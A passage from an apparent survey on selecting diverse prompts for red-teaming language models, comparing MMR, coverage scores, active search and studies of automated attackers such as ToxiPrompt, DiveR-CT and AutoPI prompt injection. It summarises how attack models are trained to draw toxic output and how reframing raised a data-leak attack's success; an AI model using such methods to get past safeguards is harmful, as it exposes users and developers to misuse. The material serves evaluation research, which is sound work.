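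The guarantee doesn't carry over to MMR with text similarity. Lin and Bilmes show that the 1998 formula has diminishing returns, because the penalty can only grow as the selection grows. They also show that it isn't monotone, because adding a near-copy can lower the total.

Their theorem also assumes a score for whole selections whose increases match the formula, but in general no such score exists. For example, three prompts with embeddings at 0, 30 and 60 degrees have a similarity of 0.87 between neighbours and 0.50 between the outer pair. If they are selected in the order 0, 30, 60, the penalties before weighting add up to 0.87 + 0.87 = 1.74. In the order 0, 60, 30, they add up to 0.50 + 0.87 = 1.37. The total for the same three prompts depends on their order, so it can't be a score for the set.

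Several researchers have therefore studied related scores that are defined on the whole set. *Diversity-Aware k-Maximum Inner Product Search Revisited* analyses two of them. When the penalty is the average similarity among the picks, the score is submodular but not monotone, and a method that builds two lists in parallel and keeps the better one is guaranteed at least a quarter of the best score, less a correction. If the penalty is instead the similarity of the closest pair, the score isn't submodular, because once a selection contains one pair of near-copies, further pairs that are no closer add nothing to the penalty.

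*Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* (2022) gives a weaker guarantee for scores that can fall as the selection grows. It multiplies the 63% by m, the fraction of its value that a selection is sure to keep as it grows. If a selection never loses more than a fifth of its value, m is 0.8 and the guarantee is 51%. This result applies only when scores are never negative, and MMR's scores are often negative. *MiA-Signature* (2026), a method for selecting summaries of long texts, combines relevance, coverage and a diversity term, and claims the 63% only for relevance and coverage.

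Another approach rewards distance between picks. Borodin, Jain and colleagues (2012), in *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates*, add the quality of a selection to the sum of the distances between all its pairs. They prove that a greedy method reaches at least half the best score, and present this as some theoretical support for MMR. In tests with 50 randomly generated items and up to seven picks, it averaged at least 97% of the best score. The proof differs from MMR in three ways:

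- It adds up distances to all earlier picks, while MMR looks only at the closest.
- At each step it counts only half of the gain in quality.
- Its distances must obey the triangle inequality, so that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. One minus cosine similarity doesn't obey it. For the prompts at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, the two short steps come to 0.13 + 0.13 = 0.26, and the direct distance is 0.50.

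The sum of distances, which is the score with the guarantee, is also a poor goal for a red team because it can rank duplicates above distinct prompts. If prompts lie along a line from 0 to 1 and the budget is four, two copies at each end have a total pairwise distance of 4, while four evenly spaced prompts have only 3.33.

| Score | Guarantee for greedy selection |
|---|---|
| Weighted coverage | 63% of the best score |
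| Quality plus sum of distances | 50%, with the changes listed above |
| Relevance minus average similarity | 25% less a correction, using two lists |
| Relevance minus similarity of the closest pair | Depends on the data |
| MMR with text similarity | None of these carries over |

Red teams can use a score with the 63% guarantee directly. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) chose 50 of 278 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. It scored each selection by adding up the similarity between each of the 278 requests and the closest one chosen. Greedy selection took less than a hundredth of a second and scored 11.1% higher than random choice. The paper compared ten selection methods, but not MMR. One of the ten, designed purely for diversity, did not improve this score.

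This kind of coverage measures how well the selected prompts represent the pool, so a group of 63 near-copies counts 63 times and an unusual attack counts once. The first pick from a large group covers most of its members, which discourages repeats, but a lone attack may never be selected. Coverage of this kind is therefore better suited to drawing a representative sample of requests than to finding rare failures.

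### Subtracting or multiplying

In practice, the way MMR combines its two terms matters more than its lack of a guarantee. Suppose that relevance estimates the chance that a prompt succeeds, and that similarity to the closest earlier pick is the chance that the prompt would expose a failure mode already covered. Prompt x has a relevance of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.05, and prompt y has 0.60 and 0.70. At λ = 0.5, x scores 0 and y scores −0.05, so MMR picks x.

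The chance of finding a new failure is the chance of success multiplied by the chance that the failure is new. This is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for x and 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 for y, so y is almost four times as likely to add to coverage.

Raising λ above 0.54 puts y ahead of x, but a third prompt, z, shows why that isn't a cure. Its success estimate is 0.80 and its similarity is 0.85:

| Prompt | Success | Similarity | MMR, λ = 0.5 | MMR, λ = 0.55 | Success × chance of being new |
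|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.000** | 0.005 | 0.0475 |
| y | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.050 | 0.015 | **0.1800** |
| z | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.025 | **0.058** | 0.1200 |

MMR ranks y above x only when λ is above 0.54, and above z only when λ is below 0.43, so no weight puts y, the best prompt, first.

The coverage formula also subtracts a penalty, but it avoids this problem because w(t) multiplies both terms. The formula equals w(t) × (1 − max same(p, s)), so the penalty can never exceed the most the prompt could contribute. Ordinary MMR doesn't multiply the penalty by w(t), so prompt y, which could contribute at most 0.60, received a penalty of 0.70 before weighting.

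Multiplying the two numbers requires both to be probabilities. A text similarity of 0.70 doesn't mean a 70% chance of the same failure, and similarity to known attacks isn't a success rate. Adding 0.2 to every relevance score leaves MMR's order unchanged but can reverse the order of the products. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* adopted MMR for prediction models that give no calibrated probabilities, because MMR needs only a relevance score and a similarity. A red team with only embeddings also lacks calibrated probabilities, so MMR suits it too. Multiplying is the better choice for a team that has success rates from earlier tests.

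The product in the table also applies only if the earlier pick was a hit. If it missed, its failure mode is not yet covered, so similarity to that pick does not reduce a new prompt's value. A tester can account for this only by checking each response before choosing the next prompt.

### Diminishing returns for repeated finds

Active search looks for rare, valuable items by testing them one at a time and using each result to choose the next. The usual version counts every find equally. In *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, Nguyen and Garnett (2023) divide the valuable items into classes and give less credit for each further find in a class. For a red team, the classes would be failure modes. In their main experiments, they value a class with m finds at log(m + 1), using the natural logarithm, and they also test the square root of m.

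| Value of one more find | First | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting all hits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square root | 1 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Logarithm | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Coverage only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest version of the method picks the item with the largest expected gain. To calculate the gain, it multiplies the probability that the item belongs to each class by the value of one more find in that class, then sums over the classes. Suppose one prompt has a 50% chance of a tenth hit on a familiar failure and another has a 10% chance of a first hit on a new one. With the logarithm, the first prompt is worth 0.5 × 0.095 = 0.048 and the second 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.069, so the method picks the second. If the tester counted all hits equally, the values would be 0.5 and 0.1, and it would pick the first. The curve takes the place of λ, and a tester can choose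 it by asking how much a tenth example is worth compared with a first.

Lin and Bilmes had used the same idea for summaries, where nobody tests anything during selection. They sort sentences into groups and take the square root of the total reward in each. After a sentence with a reward of 4, another from the same group with a reward of 9 raises that group's value from 2 to √13, or 3.6, a gain of 1.6. A sentence with a reward of only 4 from a new group adds 2, so the method picks it next. Because this score rewards variety and never subtracts for repetition, it keeps the 63% guarantee.

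For every candidate, Nguyen and Garnett's recommended version also estimates how much the remaining budget could find after each possible result. They prove that, in the worst case, no method with a practical running time can guarantee any fixed share of what the best strategy would achieve. Their proof constructs pools in which a small hidden set of items reveals the location of a much larger group. The 63% guarantee doesn't conflict with this because it compares selections made in advance, while the best strategy here can use each result to choose the next item.

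In one experiment they searched for chemical compounds in nine valuable classes among 100,000 ordinary ones. About 2% of the pool was valuable, and each method had 500 tests. These are averages over 20 runs:

| Method | Total finds | Value with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead, counts all finds equally | 415 | 13.8 |
| Looks ahead, values finds by the square root | 304 | 21.1 |
| Looks ahead, values finds by the logarithm | 269 | 23.4 |

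The method with the most variety made 35% fewer finds than the one that only counted them, but its value was 70% higher. For scale, a value of 13.8 is slightly below the 14.8 that 415 finds would be worth if they were split evenly among three classes, with none in the other six. In a search for research papers from nine publications, where 31% of the pool was valuable, variety led to only 6% fewer finds and 6% more value. Variety therefore meant losing a far larger share of finds where valuable items were rare, as successful attacks on a robust target are.

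The study also bears on whether to add or multiply. One comparison method maximised a weighted sum of reward and diversity, as MMR does, though it measured diversity differently. The simplest version of Nguyen and Garnett's method, which multiplies and looks only one step ahead, achieved a higher average value in all eight settings. Some of the differences were small, and the multiplying method had an advantage because it optimised the value the researchers measured.

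A red team would need more information than these experiments required. Nguyen and Garnett assume that the number of classes is known in advance and that each test reveals which class an item belongs to. A judge that only labels whether a response is a failure can't provide this information, and an unexpected kind of failure wouldn't fit any of the classes.

### A harmonic mean of diversity and toxicity

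Lee and Lee (2026), in *ToxiPrompt*, combine the two goals without a weight. They train an attack model in two stages, first to write varied prompts and then to draw more toxic responses from the target. To decide which saved version of the attacker to use, they calculate the harmonic mean of diversity D and toxicity T, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

**harmonic mean = 2DT / (D + T)**

The product in the numerator makes the harmonic mean low whenever either value is low. An attacker with a toxicity of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of only 0.18. For the three prompts above, with one minus similarity as the measure of novelty, the harmonic mean is 0.095 for x, 0.400 for y and 0.253 for z, which is the same order as multiplication gives. But Lee and Lee don't use the harmonic mean on single prompts. Their finished attacker writes several candidates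 and keeps the most toxic one that passes a minimum level of novelty. The second training stage uses a weighted sum of toxicity and novelty, so the method still has weights to set.

ToxiPrompt was compared with four other automated attackers on the same small Llama model. An automated scorer of abusive language measured toxicity, and diversity was one minus Self-BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences the prompts share.

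| Attacker | Diversity | Toxicity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiPrompt | 0.970 | 0.651 | 0.779 |
| CALM, the best of the others | 0.768 | 0.610 | 0.680 |

Most of the improvement comes from diversity. With CALM's toxicity and its own diversity, ToxiPrompt would still have reached a harmonic mean of 0.749. Its advantage in harmonic mean grew to 47% on a Qwen model and 55% on a Mistral model, neither of which was the target in training. Three people also rated 20 responses per method, drawn from each method's 30 most harmful. With moderate agreement, they gave ToxiPrompt's responses an average harmfulness of 0.850, compared with 0.517 for CALM's.

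The result is evidence that an attacker can become more varied and more effective at the same time. It provides little information about coverage, because Self-BLEU compares wording. An attacker that expressed one idea in a hundred different ways could score close to 1 for diversity while exposing only one failure mode.

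## When the redundancy penalty widens coverage and when it adds misses

When MMR skips a near-copy, the prompt it picks instead may expose a new failure or none at all. Researchers in document search have measured how often such a swap helps, using human labels of which parts of a topic each document covers. The results depend mainly on how many near-copies the pool contains and how many of the other candidates are useful.

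### Twenty topics with labelled subtopics

In *Beyond Independent Relevance*, Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty (2003) tested MMR-style scores on 210,158 *Financial Times* articles, using 20 topics from TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations. One topic asked for applications of robotics, and assessors had identified 35, including spot welding and inventory control. The topics had 7 to 56 such subtopics, averaging 20, and about 40 relevant documents each.

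The study introduced two measures:

**subtopic recall at K = subtopics covered by the first K documents ÷ all subtopics of the topic**

**subtopic precision at recall r = fewest documents that can reach r ÷ documents this ranking needs to reach r**

If failure modes replace subtopics, subtopic recall is the same as coverage. Subtopic precision measures how few documents a ranking needs to reach a given recall, compared with the best possible order. If the best order covers half the subtopics in 4 documents and a search engine needs 12, its subtopic precision at 50% recall is 4/12, or 0.33. This comparison adjusts for difficulty, since in some topics a single document covers many subtopics and in others each document covers only one. A weighted version also penalises a ranking for every subtopic a document mentions, so repetition lowers the score more.

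For the first task, Zhai and colleagues reordered only the relevant documents, so every candidate covered at least one subtopic. They first ranked on novelty alone and tested six ways to measure it. The best measure merged all the documents already ranked into a single text and estimated how much of the new document that text could not explain. The second best was more like MMR's, which compares a document with the most similar one already ranked. Three of the six used a different basic distance between texts, and these generally did worse than plain relevance ranking. A poor measure of similarity can therefore cancel the benefit of diversity even when every candidate is relevant.

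They then combined the best novelty measure with relevance in a multiplied score like those in the previous section. The combination beat relevance ranking at all but the lowest recall levels. Relevance ranking does well at the start because the first few documents have few earlier ones to repeat.

The second task was closer to real use. The methods reordered the top 100 search results, which included irrelevant documents:

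| Method | Subtopic precision | Change | Weighted version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance ranking | 0.332 | – | 0.468 | – |
| Relevance with strong novelty | 0.305 | −8.1% | 0.456 | −2.6% |
| Relevance with weak novelty | 0.339 | +2.1% | 0.474 | +1.2% |
| Query expansion | 0.344 | +3.6% | 0.470 | +0.4% |
| Method given the subtopics | 0.416 | +25.3% | 0.516 | +10.3% |

Query expansion adds words from the top results to the query and has no redundancy penalty, yet it improved subtopic precision more than scoring for novelty did. The method in the last row used the assessors' descriptions to search for each subtopic separately, then picked documents to cover as many subtopics as possible. Searchers would rarely have those descriptions, so Zhai and colleagues treated its score as an informal upper limit.

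With only 20 topics and no significance tests, the gains of 2% and 4% could be due to chance. The assessors also did not judge every document, and the study counted the unjudged ones as irrelevant. A method that promotes unusual documents may promote more unjudged ones, in which case the results understate the value of novelty. A red team's judge can introduce the same bias if it has no category for an unfamiliar kind of failure.

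### Why irrelevant documents rise

Zhai and colleagues suspected that rewarding novelty improved the order of the relevant documents but also moved irrelevant ones up. Relevant documents tend to overlap because they discuss the same topic. An irrelevant document doesn't overlap with them, so a redundancy penalty barely lowers its score.

To check, they deleted the irrelevant documents from both the relevance ranking and the ranking with weak novelty. Among the remaining documents, the novelty ranking was closer to the best possible order. But the deletion also improved the novelty ranking more than it improved the relevance ranking, which means irrelevant documents had been taking up more of the novelty ranking's top positions. Both parts of the suspicion were correct, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

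The weight λ in the MMR formula determines how easily a less relevant candidate is chosen over a more relevant one. At λ = 0.5, a candidate that is 0.1 less relevant is chosen if its similarity to the closest prompt already picked is more than 0.1 lower. The similarity must be more than about 0.23 lower at λ = 0.7, and more than 0.90 lower at λ = 0.9.

In *A Comparative Study of Search Result Diversification Methods*, Zheng and Fang used TREC web searches and mixed the relevant documents for each query with between 0 and 100 irrelevant ones. MMR did worse than two methods that knew the subtopics, and the gap widened as they added irrelevant documents. Another reason they give for the decline is that irrelevant documents also differ from one another. After MMR picks one, the penalty doesn't keep out the next.

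On the unaltered search results from one year, MMR scored 0.344 at its best weight, on a scale that rewards new subtopics near the top of the list. The other two methods scored 0.579 and 0.588, but they used subtopics from the answer key, so the gap mostly reflects the value of that knowledge. Their scores fell little when Zheng and Fang withheld a fifth of the subtopics. This is encouraging for red teams that know most of the failures they are looking for and can reserve places for each, an approach covered in a later section.

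The same effect probably occurs with attack prompts, although this is an inference from document search. Suppose a tester replaces ten near-copies of a working attack with ten unfamiliar prompts. If 20% of the new prompts succeed, each exposing a different new failure mode, the tester finds two more modes. If one in 200 succeeds, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition described earlier, the expected gain is 0.05 modes. In both cases the tester loses the hits the near-copies would have produced.

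Losing repeat hits doesn't lower coverage, but replacing a prompt that would have exposed a new failure with a miss does. This happened in the six-prompt example at λ = 0.3, where d1 displaced b1. A strong penalty makes such replacements more likely because a prompt that exposes a new failure often somewhat resembles earlier attacks, while a random miss may not resemble them at all.

The redundancy penalty adds misses when the pool's misses are unlike everything else, but removes them when they are near-copies of each other. For example, a pool might contain 60 rewordings of a known attack that the developer has already fixed. Similarity ranking may select all 60 because they closely resemble the known attack, producing 60 misses, while MMR picks one and marks down the rest.

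### Recent tests with language models

Most recent tests of MMR come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds passages and a language model uses them to answer a question. Their results are mixed. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes a method that used MMR alongside another diversity technique and gave more accurate answers, but two studies from 2026 found that MMR made retrieval worse.

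Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared it with similarity ranking on 250 biomedical questions. Each method chose ten passages, and MMR chose its ten from 40 candidates at λ = 0.5. A language model judged the results:

| Measure, from 0 to 1 | Similarity ranking | MMR |
|---|---|---|
| Needed information found | 0.887 | 0.775 |
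| Relevance of the passages found | 0.809 | 0.824 |
| Relevance of the answer | 0.695 | 0.658 |

Only the difference in the first row is clearly larger than the margin of error. MMR found less of the needed information, probably because it dropped passages that resembled earlier picks but contained something extra. Irrelevant text can't explain the loss, because MMR's passages were about as relevant as before. If similar prompts expose different failures, a red team could lose coverage in the same way without any fall in its attack success rate.

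Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested 450 configurations of retrieval-augmented generation systems. Switching MMR off gave one of the three largest improvements to retrieval from any single change. Another came from adding a reranker, a slower model that rescores each passage against the question. Together the three changes should have improved the retrieval score by 47%, but combining them improved it by only 17%. Levy and colleagues suggest that the reranker already removes some of the poor passages that MMR selects. Their score is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the list, whether or not those documents cover different subtopics, so it is weaker evidence about coverage.

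Brouillette and colleagues tested whether redundancy in the pool explains the disagreement. They took the two-article HotpotQA questions and added varying numbers of near-copies to the candidate passages while keeping the size of the pool fixed. They made the copies by shuffling the sentences of existing passages. The last two rows give subtopic recall for five picks, in percent:

| Copies added, as a share of the pool | 0% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 100% |
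|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a similarity above 0.95 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.30% | 1.2% | 14.7% |
| Similarity ranking | **78.7** | **76.7** | 71.1 | 54.5 | 52.6 |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 72.8 | 73.0 | **73.0** | **73.3** | **74.6** |

MMR's recall hardly changes across the table, while similarity ranking's recall falls by 26 points as copies fill its five places. MMR overtakes similarity ranking somewhere between 0.12% and 0.30% of pairs being near-copies. In a pool of 100, that is 6 to 15 pairs, which a single group of four to six copies would produce. An attack model trained only to succeed could easily generate a more repetitive pool.

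The experiment is a harsh test of similarity ranking because half the copies came from the articles that each question needed. Redundancy from ordinary processing had a smaller effect. When Brouillette and colleagues cut the passages into 60-word pieces that overlapped by 75%, MMR with a tuned weight scored 76.6 on HotpotQA, compared with 75.0 for similarity ranking. On MuSiQue, where questions need two to four passages, MMR scored 85.0 and similarity ranking scored 73.2.

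The choice of weight had a large effect in the pool without added copies:

| Selection | Subtopic recall | Average distance between picks |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity ranking | 78.7 | 0.450 |
| MMR, λ = 0.9 | 78.0 | 0.463 |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 72.8 | 0.505 |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | 58.6 | 0.574 |
| MMR, λ = 0.3 | 48.1 | 0.630 |

Recall falls at every step as the picks move further apart, so a tester who chose the most varied selection would choose the one that found the least. Brouillette and colleagues explain that the articles a question needs lie close to it in the embedding space, and therefore fairly close to each other, so a strong penalty steers the selection away from them. In a pool of attack prompts, different failures may lie further apart than these articles do, or just as close together.

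Lowering λ below 0.5 also adds little variety. Gao and colleagues measured the average similarity between six picks on science questions from the ARC set. It fell from 0.391 to 0.299 when they lowered λ from 0.9 to 0.5, but only to 0.277 when they lowered λ further to 0.2.

Redundancy matters less when one good result is enough. Brouillette and colleagues found no significant difference between tuned MMR and similarity ranking on SciFact, a set of scientific claims that mostly have a single relevant document, however many copies they added. If the prompts in the pool can trigger only one of a target's failure modes, diversity can't raise the number found above one, but it may help find that one if similarity ranking is using up the budget on misses.

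The effects also appeared in the answers. With no copies added, a Qwen model gave exactly the right answer to 50.8% of HotpotQA questions using similarity ranking and 47.6% using MMR at λ = 0.7. In the most redundant pools, it answered 41.7% correctly using similarity ranking and 47.8% using MMR.

Brouillette and colleagues argue that earlier studies reached opposite conclusions because their pools differed. The favourable ones generally used redundant material, such as long texts cut into chunks, while Bal and Puhan's collection was fairly free of repetition. They propose a rule for choosing between the methods:

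1. Make a selection by similarity ranking.
2. Calculate the effective number of distinct items in it from their similarities. For five items this is 1 if all five are copies and 5 if they have nothing in common.
3. Use MMR if the number is lower than the number of separate pieces of evidence the question needs. Otherwise keep the similarity ranking.

The rule averaged 74.8% recall across all levels of redundancy, compared with 65.7% for similarity ranking and 73.3% for MMR at λ = 0.7. It switched to MMR for 0.7% of questions in the pools without added copies and for 92.9% in the most redundant pools.

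A red team can't use the third step as it stands, because it wants as many failures as it can find and doesn't know how many exist. The closest case in the study is TREC-COVID, where a query has 493 relevant documents on average. The rule chose MMR for every query there, which lowered recall by up to 1.7 points in pools with few or no added copies and raised it by 12.9 points in the most redundant ones. A team that expects many failure modes might accept a similar trade-off.

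The team can also measure the share of near-copies in its own pool before running anything. The share at which MMR starts to help won't be exactly 0.12% to 0.30%, since it ranged from below 0.06% to about 0.6% across the datasets and embedding models Brouillette and colleagues tried. There is little reason to use a strong penalty if no pairs have a similarity above 0.95, but good reason to use at least a mild one if the pool has several percent near-copies.

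### As the picks accumulate

The penalty also changes as MMR picks more prompts. A candidate's similarity to its closest pick never falls, and eventually every remaining candidate is close to a pick. The penalties are then nearly equal, so relevance decides the order again.

Embeddings drawn as arrows on a flat page make the effect easy to calculate. Suppose the pool fills the quarter-circle from 0 to 90 degrees and the picks are evenly spaced, with one at each end:

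| Number of picks | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest angle between a candidate and its closest pick | 45° | 22.5° | 9° | 5° |
| Smallest penalty before weighting | 0.707 | 0.924 | 0.988 | 0.996 |

The largest possible penalty is always 1, so the penalties of different candidates can differ by as much as 0.293 with two picks but by at most 0.004 with ten.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the pool takes much longer to fill. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the weight had almost as much influence on 18 picks as on 6. The average similarity between picks was 0.115 higher at λ = 0.9 than at λ = 0.2 with 6 picks, and 0.111 higher with 18.

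A pool of a few large prompt families reaches the limit sooner. Suppose it has eight families, with a similarity of 0.9 within each and 0.3 between them. Once MMR has picked one prompt from each family, every remaining candidate has a penalty of 0.9. If the budget allows 30 more picks and the family most similar to known attacks is large enough, all 30 could come from it. The first pass would still have sampled all eight families, but an attack doesn't work every time, and MMR might never try a second prompt from a family whose first one happened to miss.

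Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, found a related problem in training attack models, which they call novelty stagnation. An earlier method rewarded the attacker for prompts with a low average similarity to all its previous ones. As the history grows, each prompt affects that average less. Suppose a prompt has an average similarity of 0.2 to the 9 prompts before it. An exact copy would then have an average of (9 × 0.2 + 1) / 10 = 0.28. With 999 earlier prompts, the copy's average would be only 0.2008. The attacker can therefore find one unusual prompt and keep repeating it for almost the full reward.

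MMR avoids this because its penalty uses the maximum similarity rather than an average. However, it treats the second and thirtieth prompts from a family alike.

The remedy in DiveR-CT is to average over only the 16 most similar earlier prompts. If the attacker starts repeating itself, the copies fill those 16 places and the reward soon drops close to its minimum. Zhao and colleagues compared this with using the whole history and with using only the single closest prompt, which is the nearest equivalent of MMR's penalty. Higher diversity scores are better:

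| Earlier prompts compared | Attack success rate | Diversity of wording | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.2% | 0.792 | 0.117 |
| 16 closest | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.123 |
| 1 closest | 68.2% | 0.837 | 0.113 |

The differences in diversity of meaning are no larger than the variation between training runs, so this comparison gives little reason to prefer 16 prompts to one. The change had a larger effect when Zhao and colleagues added it to the earlier method, raising diversity of meaning from 0.083 to 0.102 at a similar success rate.

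DiveR-CT also stops rewarding the attacker for making a response more harmful once it passes a set threshold. Zhao and colleagues varied this threshold, which let them measure how much the success rate fell as diversity rose. An attacker trained mainly to succeed had a success rate of 88.5% and a semantic diversity score of 0.010. DiveR-CT raised diversity to 0.110 while success fell only 1.6 points, to 86.9%. When the success rate was lowered to 48.5%, diversity rose only to 0.128. The main target was a small, weakly defended model, and success may fall more for the same gain in diversity on a robust one.

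These scores describe the prompts and don't count failure modes. The study comes closest to measuring coverage in a test with a different safety classifier, where DiveR-CT found attacks related to cybersecurity and the comparison methods found none.

A red team could borrow the idea of using several neighbours for MMR's penalty, although neither study tested this. If the penalty is the average similarity to the three closest picks, a candidate from one of the eight families has a penalty of 0.9 when its family already has three picks, and (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.5 when its family has only one. The selection then favours families with fewer picks until each has three. But the first repeat gets a smaller penalty than under ordinary MMR, so some families may get a second prompt before others have had their first. The change is therefore better suited to a team that wants a few examples of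 each failure than to one whose budget barely covers one prompt per family.

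## Different prompts and different failures

The redundancy penalty compares the texts of prompts, while coverage counts failures. MMR widens coverage only if prompts that look different tend to expose different failures and near-copies tend to expose the same one. Three invented prompts break both halves of that assumption:

1. Write a news report claiming that the new mayor is dangerous.
2. Write a news report claiming that the new vaccine is dangerous.
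3. Draft some journalism warning readers about our city's menacing leader.

Prompts 1 and 2 differ by one word, but a target that obeys both has failed in two ways, by smearing a person and by spreading medical misinformation. Prompts 1 and 3 share no words but ask for the same thing. Suppose all three are equally relevant and similarity is measured by shared words. If the tester has already picked prompt 1, MMR picks prompt 3 next and puts off prompt 2, the only one that would reveal a new failure.

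### Words, embeddings and labels

Self-BLEU is a common measure of how much wording the prompts in a set share. For each prompt, it calculates the shares of single words, two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that also appear in the other prompts. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and averages the result over the set. For prompts 1 and 2 the shares are 10/11, 8/10, 6/9 and 5/8, so Self-BLEU is 0.74. For prompts 1 and 3 it is 0. Researchers often report diversity as one minus Self-BLEU, so the pair that exposes two failures scores 0.26 and the pair that exposes one scores 1.

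Word overlap takes almost no compute and is good at finding copies of a template. However, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) note in *AUTOPI* that attackers can inflate their diversity scores by changing letter case or adding irrelevant openings, whether the scores are based on word overlap or embeddings.

A sentence embedding reflects meaning, so it would probably place prompt 3 close to prompt 1. But a single similarity score combines a prompt's topic, tone and method of attack. As a result, prompts that apply one method to twenty topics can look more varied than prompts that apply several methods to one topic.

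Damianakis and Psounis tried to separate method from topic. Their attacker, AutoPI, writes prompt injections by working through a list of 132 constructions, which fall into 34 techniques. They compared its successes against a Qwen model with those of rival attackers, after replacing each attack's goal and any names with placeholders. They told one embedding model to represent rhetorical strategy and gave the other no instruction. The figures are for 98 successes per attacker:

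| Attacker | Techniques used | Average distance, strategy embedding | Average distance, general embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full search | 22.9 | 0.47 | 0.48–0.50 |
| PIMiner | 20.4 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Climbing the Hill | 16.5 | 0.32 | 0.48–0.50 |

Climbing the Hill's attacks are much less diverse than AutoPI's when measured with the strategy embedding, but about as diverse when measured with the general one. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful attacks use the same technique. A general embedding can therefore place attacks far apart even when they rely on the same idea, and changing the embedding model may change which method ranks as more diverse.

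Labels avoid distances altogether by sorting results into a fixed list of kinds. A harm label describes what the target did wrong, and a technique label describes how the prompt brought it about. The choice matters, as He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, found when they tested an automated attacker for AI agents with four different language models writing the attacks. They measured how evenly the confirmed vulnerabilities were spread:

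**evenness = −Σ p · ln p ÷ ln K**

Here p is the share of vulnerabilities in each category and K is the number of categories. The score is 1 when all categories have equal shares. With four categories, it is 0.42 when one has 85% of the vulnerabilities and the others have 5% each. The four models scored almost the same when vulnerabilities were grouped by injection method, from 0.77 to 0.79, but ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 when they were grouped by harmful consequence. A tester who recorded only methods would have missed that one model's vulnerabilities mostly led to the same few kinds of harm.

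Recording only harms, by contrast, can miss failures that depend on how a prompt is framed. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test on GPT-4o in which reframing one data-leak attack raised its success rate from 0% to as much as 100%. A tester who tried only one prompt for that harm could have recorded the model as safe.

Labels also contain errors. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label each successful attack three times and kept the labels that at least two runs gave. Only 73% of the successes from AutoPI's first pass through its list showed the construction that the attack model had been told to use. Labels attached to prompts when they are written are therefore a poor substitute for labels based on the finished text.

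Even prompts with the same label can have different outcomes. In its first pass, AutoPI wrote one attack per construction for each test scenario, and the successful attacks covered 26 of the 34 techniques. The full search added three more versions of each failed attack, with the same construction but a new angle, and raised coverage to 31. Extra attempts of any kind might have found some of the five additional techniques. Still, MMR would have lowered the scores of many of the new versions because they resembled attacks that had failed.

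### Grouping errors into faults

None of these measures identifies the cause of a failure, which lies in the target. Software engineers make the same distinction between a failure, which is a wrong result, and a fault, which is the defect behind it. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, proposed a way to estimate the number of faults in an image classifier:

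1. Run the classifier and collect the images it gets wrong.
2. Use a separate image network, VGG-16, to describe each image with 512 numbers, then add the correct class and the class the classifier chose.
3. Compress these descriptions and group the images that lie close together, setting aside those that fit no group.
4. Count each group, or cluster, as one fault.

One classifier of handwritten digits made 1,215 errors on test images and 8,055 on training images, which together formed 85 clusters. Across six pairings of classifier and dataset, the number of clusters ranged from 85 to 187.

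To check that a cluster shares a cause, Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained the classifier with 85% of the cluster's images added to its training data. They then tested it on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. They did this for the ten largest clusters of two classifiers:

| Images the retrained classifier got right | 12-layer network | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the same cluster | 66.6% | 69.0% |
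| Images from other clusters | 27.7% | 29.8% |

The original classifiers got all of these images wrong, so the clusters capture something about causes. But similarity can also mislead. About a third of the held-out images stayed wrong although similar ones had been corrected, and more than a quarter of the images in other clusters were corrected although they looked different. The extra training itself may explain some of the corrections in other clusters.

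A developer could run the same check on a language model by training it to resist most of the hits in a suspected failure mode, then rerunning the remaining hits and those from other modes. Modes that disappear together should count as one. There is some evidence that such repairs can be narrow. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which training on attacks concentrated on two templates raised the success rate of an unseen attack family from 25.7% to 30.7%.

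### Measuring the diversity of a whole set

Aghababaeyan and colleagues then asked whether more diverse sets of images reveal more faults. Their main measure was geometric diversity. It treats each image's list of numbers as an arrow and calculates the squared volume of the box that the arrows span. If V is a table with one row per image, the formula is:

**geometric diversity = det(V · Vᵀ)**

For two arrows of length 1 with cosine similarity s, this is 1 − s², which is 1 when the arrows are at right angles and 0 when they are identical.

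MMR's penalty depends only on the closest earlier pick, but this determinant depends on every similarity in the set. Suppose the first two picks have a similarity of 0 to each other, and a tester is considering four candidates for the third place:

| Similarity to the two picks | MMR penalty before weighting | Geometric diversity of all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
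| 0.9 and 0 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.02 |

The last candidate is almost a blend of the two picks, so it adds hardly any volume. Geometric diversity ranks it below a near-copy of one pick, while MMR ranks it above. Which ranking is better for red-teaming depends on whether a combination of two attacks can succeed where each fails alone.

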